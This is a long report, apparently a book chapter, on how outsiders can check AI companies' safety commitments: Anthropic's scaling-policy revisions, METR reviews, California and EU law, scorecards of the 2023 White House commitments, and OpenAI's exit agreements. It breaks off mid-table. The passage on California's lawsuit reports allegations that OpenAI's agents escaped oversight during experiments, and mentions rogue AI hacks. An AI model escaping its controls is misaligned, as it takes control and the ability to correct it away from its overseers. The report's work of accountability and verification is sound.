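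Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is about to build a highly capable model and that no competitor soon will, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and that its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises depend on what Anthropic believes about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards. The company warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and outsiders will have even less.

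### Karnofsky's case and the critics' answer

Anthropic's central argument for the rewrite is that developers face a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on all of them together, so if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. GovAI also reports the argument that a company that must halt when its model crosses a line has a strong incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

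Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite inside Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He did not work at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky thinks specific hard commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. He argues that the policy had always allowed for revision if rivals did not match it. He also wants people to judge each change on its merits, and worries that a strong presumption against changes makes companies afraid to admit errors. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy at the start if he had expected every revision to meet such a presumption.

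Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had also understood the old policy to mean that if Anthropic's models outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them." In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled conversations in which Anthropic employees contrasted the RSP with the company's vaguer promises, and said that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it.

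The texts partly support Karnofsky. Every version since 2023 has let the board amend the policy, and the 2024 footnote covered the possibility of reckless rivals. But the 2023 escape clause was far narrower than the 2026 reasoning, and readers who relied on that version had no warning that ordinary competition would be enough to justify a change. The employees' private assurances may have been sincere, but they created no obligation and left no public record.

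Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's essay asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. The question was fair, because a prediction is much better evidence of good judgment if someone can produce the dated original.

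Nobody can now establish whether Anthropic would have paused, because the company removed its commitment to do so before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. Anthropic describes that choice as likely to arise but says it has not faced it yet.

### Reading the document

Anthropic makes it fairly easy to compare versions of the policy by keeping the old ones online and offering a "redline," a copy with the changes marked, for several of them on its policy page. Version 3.0, which changed the most, has no redline, so readers have to compare it with version 2.2 themselves.

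Summaries of policy changes are a poor substitute for the policy itself because they can omit dropped commitments. The web page's entry for March 2025 reports that Anthropic "adopted a general commitment" to reconsider its danger thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The changelog inside the policy also reports this, but adds that Anthropic will no longer promise to define the tests for each safety level before it builds models at the level below. The web page doesn't mention this earlier promise, which the new commitment replaced.

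The timing of an amendment is also informative. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at this level. That may be right, but when a company changes a standard a week before first having to meet it, outsiders have reason to ask whether the company could have met the old one.

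The wording of each commitment matters as much as its dates. Under the current policy, Anthropic "will" publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so a seven-month gap would clearly break the commitment. If an employee reports a breach, and the company confirms both the breach and a material safety risk, it "will" notify the board but only "may" tell the public. It "will work toward" outside review of its Risk Reports and "will strive" to avoid weakening safety goals merely because it can't meet them. A reader couldn't catch the company failing to "work toward" or "strive" for something.

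A reader also needs to find out who decides whether Anthropic's plans go ahead. Staff draft the Risk Report, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the assessment is adequate and make that decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterward. The board and the trust must both approve the report in only one case, when the decision to proceed depends largely on a "marginal risk" argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals create anyway.

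| Step | Who acts | What the public must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | Anthropic's staff | The Risk Report, with a notice of each redaction |
| Decide whether to proceed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The reasoning in the report |
| Inform the board and trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nothing |
| Approve a report that depends on marginal risk | Board and trust | The marginal risk argument, but no vote or date |
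| Investigate an alleged breach | Anthropic, with quarterly updates to the board | Nothing |
| Check yearly whether the company followed its procedures | An outside reviewer | Nothing |
| Amend the policy | The same two executives propose, and the board approves after consulting the trust | The new version and a changelog |

Whether a decision needs approval from Anthropic's board and trust depends on a judgment call. A Risk Report must discuss competitors if Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies its decision even "partly" by marginal risk, but the board and trust must approve the decision only if that argument plays "a major role." The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls about its interpretation. The officer is one of the two people whose decision would need approval, and may therefore decide whether approval is required.

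Employees provide some protection against abuse of that discretion. At least 200 of them must receive the complete report, and they could object if the public version was misleading. The outside review of procedures could provide more protection. It is the one step designed to check whether Anthropic follows its own policy, but the company has not promised to publish the result.

### Matching promises to dates

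Promises with a date attached are the easiest to check, and the clearest example is one Google made in 2023. Google and other developers promised the White House that they would publish a report, including safety evaluations, for each significant new model. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without one. It published a short model card on April 16 and a fuller one on April 28.

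Anyone could establish these dates from Google's own website, without access to test results or an employee. Only the meaning of "release" was open to dispute. Google told TechCrunch that the model was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available, which happened on June 17. The card was 22 days late if release means the day the public could first use the model, and 62 days early by Google's definition. By the time it was published, millions of people could have been using an undocumented model for weeks. A promise to publish "no later than the day anyone outside the company can use the model" would have prevented this dispute.

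The same comparison works for a few of Anthropic's duties.

| Duty | Promised | Actual | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: document Gemini 2.5 Pro | With the release (March 25, 2025) | April 16, 2025 | Anyone |
| Anthropic: repeat its model evaluations | Within three months | Three days late, in 2024 | Anthropic, which disclosed it |
| Anthropic: publish Risk Reports | Every three to six months | February and August 2026 | Anyone |
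| Anthropic: build an internal team or system that finds ways around its safeguards as well as outside hackers do | January 1, 2027 | October 6, 2026 | Anthropic sets the test and judges the result |

Anthropic itself reported the three-day delay in a review of its first year under the policy. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities and that tests in one domain had not been designed around the sixfold buffer. No outsider could have discovered these lapses, so the disclosure counts in the company's favor. Its remedies were less reassuring, because it doubled the interval between evaluations and dropped the buffer requirement.

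The August *Risk Report* (2026) came out about six months after the first one, near the end of the permitted range. The next is due by February 2027, and anyone will be able to check whether it is published by then.

The goal in the last row comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of targets that the company grades publicly but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording from February 2026, so readers can see that the company did not quietly lower the target. Anthropic compared its automated system's findings with those from reward programs it ran for outside hackers between April and September. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic announced success on October 19, about two and a half months early, but they would need both sets of findings to confirm that it met the goal.

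### A duty that depends on Anthropic's own judgment

Some of the most important duties in the RSP apply only after Anthropic decides that it has crossed a threshold. The threshold for automating AI research, for example, is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation.

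Doubling the pace of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again on July 8, when it clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

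METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared the public August report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2," while the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed" it. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

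This was a close call, not an obvious evasion. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward "not crossed" in July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its findings on November 6 that Anthropic had crossed the line (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

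Four days later Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It said so in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Zinner traced the change in the company's position by comparing three versions of one paragraph. In the October 26 version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence stating that no current model exceeded it.

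The practical consequences are still unclear. The RSP requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had crossed it. The company may therefore have met the threshold without having any model that triggers the review. Even without that trigger, the trust can demand an outside review of any Risk Report, a power it has had since April 2026.

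The reviews METR has already published also fell short of the process the policy describes. Under the RSP, reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. For METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. None of this broke the policy, because Anthropic had not concluded in August that a full review was mandatory.

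### What the law adds

Under the RSP, Anthropic could have waited until its next Risk Report, possibly as late as February 2027, to disclose that it had met the threshold. It disclosed this in November because securities law penalizes misleading investors. A legal duty can thus make a published policy more informative even when the law has nothing to do with AI safety.

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. A repeat of Google's 22-day gap could now break the law. However, the statute exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and a company might try to fit an "experimental" release into that exemption. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026)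 describe the approach as letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Contributors to that report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

Anthropic keeps the RSP separate from the framework it is legally required to follow. A footnote in the policy refers readers to "separate compliance frameworks" for laws such as SB 53. If a promise in the RSP, such as the trust's approval of certain Risk Reports, is missing from that framework, Anthropic could probably break it without violating the duty to follow the framework. The ban on false statements is broader. It covers materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them, so it could apply to a Risk Report. The exemption for reasonable statements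 made in good faith would protect most disputed judgments, including the one about a factor of 1.97.

There has been little enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The group relied entirely on published documents, so outsiders can find a possible breach by comparing a policy with a model report, but vague drafting gives the company a defense.

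State officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definitions mostly require death, injury or a catastrophe. California has still pursued the case. The Attorney General's office served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), and the state sued in November.

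California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during experiments but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. If the case reaches trial, the state could obtain internal records that comparing published policies would not reveal. There appears to be no public record of a fine under SB 53.

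In the EU, regulators receive fuller documents from AI developers than the public does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. A signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework and, by the time a model goes on sale, a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must also periodically assess whether it has followed the framework and send the AI Office the result.

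The public is entitled only to summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove commercially sensitive material and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office can compare a developer's full framework with the developer's account of its conduct, which readers of the RSP mostly can't do. But the Office owes companies confidentiality, so a breach it resolved in private correspondence might never become public.

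## Scoring sixteen companies on their 2023 White House commitments

Checking one company's policy line by line, as outsiders have done with the RSP, is slow, but a scorecard can be used to assess many companies against the same criteria. Wang and colleagues designed one for the voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023. These included Google's promise to publish a report on each significant new model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The White House set no penalties for breaches and provided no way to monitor compliance, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly.

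### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

The White House's three-page document does not explain what would count as keeping a commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 items, each quoting the original wording, and wrote a pass-or-fail test for each. For example, to pass the item on "empowering trust and safety teams," a company had to name such a team and show that the team had the resources or authority to deal with risks.

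This item is the closest to a structural safety commitment, and only Google and Inflection passed it. Google's trust and safety team reviews products before launch. OpenAI had set up its Safety and Security Committee but failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team.

The researchers counted only what each company had published itself by December 31, 2024. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. They read each company's main documents, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed on each item.

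Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people awarding points at random, at about the study's average rate, would agree half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

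### The results

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four points (13.3%).

| Commitment | Items | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find dangerous flaws ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
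| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 23% | Palantir, by default |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 14 of the 16 |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | Anthropic |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | Google |
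| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None |

The 92% for labeling is misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment. Anthropic got all four of its labeling points by default. Without those items, it has 20 of 26 points, or 77%, almost exactly Google's score.

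How the items are weighted also affects the ranking. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and protecting model weights for only three, so the total favors companies that publish a lot. If every commitment counted equally, Microsoft would overtake Google for third place and the overall average would fall to 49%.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of that gap comes from the scoring method, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each received two points for belonging to the forum.

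### Anthropic's score on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The commitment to protect them has three items.

| Item | What the researchers found for Anthropic | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures specific to the weights | Anthropic described several, including controls that require two people to act together | 1 |
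| A program to detect threats from insiders | The RSP referred to one | 1 |
| Access to the weights only for staff who need it | The RSP described tools for managing access but did not say that they restricted access to the weights | 0 |

Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 66.7%. OpenAI and Microsoft got the same score, but they passed the item on access and failed the one on insiders.

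Anthropic could have earned the missing point by publishing one sentence confirming that only staff who needed the weights had access to them. That would have raised its total to 25 points and tied it with OpenAI for first place. If Anthropic already had such a rule, publishing it would not have improved its security.

The two points Anthropic did receive don't reflect how well the measures work. It would still have received the point for insiders after its May 2025 decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, because that point depends only on whether a program exists.

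### What the scores measure

A score in this study measures how much of its promised behavior a company has disclosed in its own publications. A company that keeps a promise without publishing anything about it therefore scores the same as one that ignores the promise, while one that publishes convincing documents scores well even if its staff don't follow them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without leaving public evidence. They argue that judging by public evidence is still fair because the companies made their promises publicly and said they supported transparency.

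A missing point is stronger evidence for some items than for others. A company that committed to public reporting and published nothing has broken its commitment. Rewards for reporting flaws also have to be public, because outsiders can't respond to an offer they don't know about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with a reward program has a 95% chance of earning the point and a company without one has a 2% chance. An observer who initially thought it 50% likely that a company had a program would lower that estimate to about 5% after seeing the company miss the point.

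Companies have good reason to say little about how they protect their weights, because the details could help a thief. Perhaps a company with strong protection has only a 30% chance of publishing enough to earn a point, and a company with weak protection has a 15% chance. An observer who was 50% confident that a company's protection was strong would then become 67% confident if it earned the point, and would drop to only 45% if it didn't. Ten of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, but those scores are therefore weak evidence that their weights were poorly protected.

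Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it, but they point out that at least one company passed each of the three items, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. Their argument is reasonable for general statements, such as confirming that an insider program exists. But a company with weak security can make such statements just as easily. The details that would be convincing, such as test results or the gaps investigators found, are also the most useful to an attacker. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine those details, and six companies agreed in a September 2026 White House accord to hire outside auditors.

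This commitment was also hard to score for companies it didn't fit. Palantir received full marks because the researchers did not believe it developed frontier models. The average score is 22.9% in the paper's detailed results but 17% in its abstract, which counts Palantir as zero. The researchers judged Meta on Llama 3.3 and gave it zero, although the commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights and Meta had already released that model's weights for anyone to download.

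A company's publications may be accurate but describe only part of its conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if a company also did things that undermined those steps.

The study also can't show that the commitments caused what it found, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. One of Salesforce's points, awarded for protecting children, relies on a source from 2019, four years before Salesforce made its commitment.

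### Two other scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, assigned the grades. They considered journalism, lawsuits and safety tests as well as company documents, so a company's conduct could lower its grade even if the company had published nothing about it. They also had five companies' answers to the institute's 35-question survey. The institute can't check most of what companies report, so it has to assume that official statements are true. The index does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little.

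The six domains count equally, so governance makes up a sixth of the overall grade. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and legal mandate. The panel graded each domain as a whole, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness and does not claim to measure safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in three domains, which cover how a company builds a model, the model itself, and its use after release. No domain is devoted to governance. One group of nine indicators covers computing power, including how companies allocate it.

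| Company | White House study | AI Safety Index, overall (out of 4.3) | AI Safety Index, governance | Transparency index, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | B | Middle |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | C | Middle |
| Google | 77% | 2.01 | C- | Middle |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | D+ | Middle |
| Z.ai | – | 0.88 | F | – |
| Alibaba | – | 0.87 | D- | Middle |
| xAI | – | 0.65 | F | Bottom |
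| DeepSeek | – | 0.47 | F | Middle |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | Bottom |
| IBM | 53% | – | – | Top |

Only four companies appear in all three scorecards, and Meta comes last among them every time. OpenAI leads the White House study and is second in the AI Safety Index, but Anthropic, Google and Amazon all beat it in the transparency index. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency, the highest score in that index's history, but was average in the White House study. DeepSeek failed the AI Safety Index, partly because it has no published safety framework, but was in the middle group for transparency.

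Agreement among the rankings is weaker evidence than it looks. All three scorecards rely heavily on the companies' own publications, so a company that published a misleading document could improve its standing in all of them. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani also worked on both the White House study and the transparency index.

### Grades for governance and whistleblowing

Anthropic's B for governance is the highest grade any company received in any domain except information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+. However, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, almost five months before outsiders could read the agreement that governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the panel graded the company's structure without knowing who could overrule the trustees.

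The panel's comments are more useful than the grades for checking specific safeguards. The panel notes that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and that nobody can tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A reader could check each point against the company's documents.

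Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had described theirs in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints and on checking that the system works.

The panel also compared policies with conduct, which the White House study did not attempt. It found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for example, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it. Such comparisons depend on complaints becoming public. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some panelists found little to assess, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The lack of reports could mean that employees had nothing to complain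 about or that they had no safe way to complain.

### How companies can game an indicator

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to score well on it. Brundage and colleagues apply the idea to compliance, where companies may work toward the metric instead of the outcome it is meant to measure. The result is also called "safetywashing," which *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes as creating an appearance of safety through disclosures or formal metrics that do little to improve safety.

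One point in the White House study was very easy to earn. All 16 companies passed the item on joining a forum for safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The researchers partly guarded against this with a harder item on whether the forum shared sensitive information about risks. They found no evidence that the consortium did, so membership alone did not earn that point.

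A company's score also depends on the effort it puts into paperwork. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those whose reports the researchers compiled. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies prepared their own: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs had the three highest scores. Companies that are already open may be more willing to write a report, so writing one may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic did not write one, yet it earned nearly every point that OpenAI did and several more.

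Scorers have tried several remedies. Stanford CRFM revised the indicators for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and raised the standard for several of them so that disclosures would be useful. The Future of Life Institute leaves the weighting to its experts, which makes it harder for a company to find the easiest way to raise its grade. But this also means outsiders can't reproduce the grades, and the institute keeps each expert's marks confidential.

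A third remedy is to use several indicators that are hard to improve together. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes this for measuring whether people can detect a model's misbehavior by reading its written reasoning. If a developer improved one number and neglected the others, the results would look inconsistent. This would probably work better for test results than for governance documents, which a company can easily make consistent.

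### Whether scoring has changed conduct

The best evidence that scorecards change anything is in what companies publish. The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the Stanford team began asking companies to submit reports. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. According to Wan and colleagues, companies also set up internal processes for preparing these disclosures, which is a change in conduct, but only in how they handle disclosure.

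Much of the improvement did not last. The fall to 40 in 2025 is hard to interpret because the indicators were tougher and new companies had been added, but some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

The AI Safety Index has had a similar effect on disclosure. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it a win for transparency that, for the first time, five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not. xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F, though the panel had many other reasons for that, including the company's weak testing and reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors.

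There is less evidence that grades influence decisions about safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), drawing on the index, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These companies also had the four highest grades. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. The panel criticized the change sharply, but Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+.

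The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 transparency index all scored near the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little to gain from very high ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to value transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

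Scores may also work indirectly, by giving campaigners and journalists information they can use. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that found an older index of technology and telecommunications companies gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. The analysis was based on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups.

To make changes in conduct easier to see, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies would still be describing their own conduct, but employees, auditors and regulators could dispute specific, dated claims.

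## OpenAI's exit agreements and what insiders can report

Employees can dispute a company's account of itself only if they can afford to, and for years OpenAI made this very expensive for those who left. Its exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. Staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. Business Insider noted when the terms became public that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay.

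Vox (2024) revealed OpenAI's exit agreements on May 17, 2024. The agreements banned criticism of the company for life, and even admitting that an agreement existed would breach it, according to a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The clause stayed hidden for so long because the people who knew about it had generally signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

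Documents that came out over the following days showed how OpenAI had pressured departing employees to sign. It gave at least one of them seven days, although the original contract had allowed 60. When people objected to losing their equity, the company raised the possibility of excluding them from tender offers, the occasional chances for a private company's shareholders to sell their shares for cash.

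Altman wrote on May 18 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Four days later, Vox published incorporation documents from April 2023 with his signature, as Business Insider reported. The signature shows that he had the opportunity to read the provision, though it doesn't prove that he did.

### What OpenAI withdrew, and what employees asked for

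On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the nondisparagement clause from its exit papers and to release people who had already agreed to it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticize the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated one, so the exception may have covered some of the people who knew the most.

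The message did not deal with tender offers. In July, the five senators who asked about the 20% computing pledge also asked OpenAI to give up any power to keep critics out of these sales. OpenAI repeated in reply that it would not cancel vested equity. Outsiders also could not check that OpenAI had released everyone. A few former employees confirmed publicly that they had received the message, but anyone who hadn't was still bound not to discuss their exit agreement.

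On June 4, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate against critics by hindering any vested economic benefit.
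- They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- They would let staff raise such concerns publicly too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks came from conduct that was still legal. They also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives, and most of the mechanisms that outsiders try to verify are structures of this kind.

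All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, less than two weeks after the company had withdrawn its threat. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

### What silence is worth

Few former employees criticized OpenAI's safety practices before May 2024, but how much this should have reassured outsiders depends on what those employees stood to lose by speaking out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that former staff are free to speak, and that the chance of at least one objecting publicly within a year is 60% if the company neglects safety and 10% if it doesn't. After a year of silence, an observer who started out 50% confident that the company didn't neglect safety would be 69% confident. If an exit agreement cut the chances of an objection to 6% and 1%, the same silence would raise the observer's confidence only to 51%.

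OpenAI's agreement hindered outside verification more than an ordinary gag agreement would, because signers also had to keep its existence secret. Observers who didn't know about it would have estimated a probability of 69% when the evidence justified 51%.

Former employees can partly fix this by stating that they are free to speak, as some did in 2024. A few also proposed posting a dated statement each year that the writer has signed no agreement whose existence is secret. Anyone who later signed one would stop updating the statement. The idea comes from internet companies that use similar notices to signal that they have received a secret government order. It works only if enough people post statements for a missing update to be noticeable.

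Critics who have a lot to lose by speaking are more likely to be sincere. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk nearly $2 million is strong evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI, though much weaker evidence that he was right.

### What insiders can establish

Often only insiders can report that a request was refused, a review was skipped or a decision was made under pressure. OpenAI employees supplied the evidence that managers turned down the Superalignment team's requests for computing power and that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board had reviewed it.

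Insiders can also reveal pressure on what the company publishes. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who later led the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal, cited publishing constraints as one reason for leaving OpenAI in October 2024. If they are right, outsiders counting OpenAI's safety papers would have missed work that the company held back, and could not have learned this from the papers themselves.

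In April 2025, the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time for testing models from months to days. A spokesperson said OpenAI's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested the description was not very fair. Published test results could not settle this, because they don't show what testers would have found with more time.

But insiders often know less than outsiders assume. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it." An employee could therefore honestly report seeing no breach even if one had occurred in another department.

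### Weighing an insider's account

A reader can test an insider's account by asking what the insider saw, whether documents support the account, whether other sources are independent, what the insider stood to gain or lose, and how the company responded. The table applies these questions to Jan Leike's statement on resigning as co-head of the Superalignment team, and to the anonymous accounts that half a dozen people gave Kahn about the same team.

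| Question | Leike's statement | The anonymous accounts |
|---|---|---|
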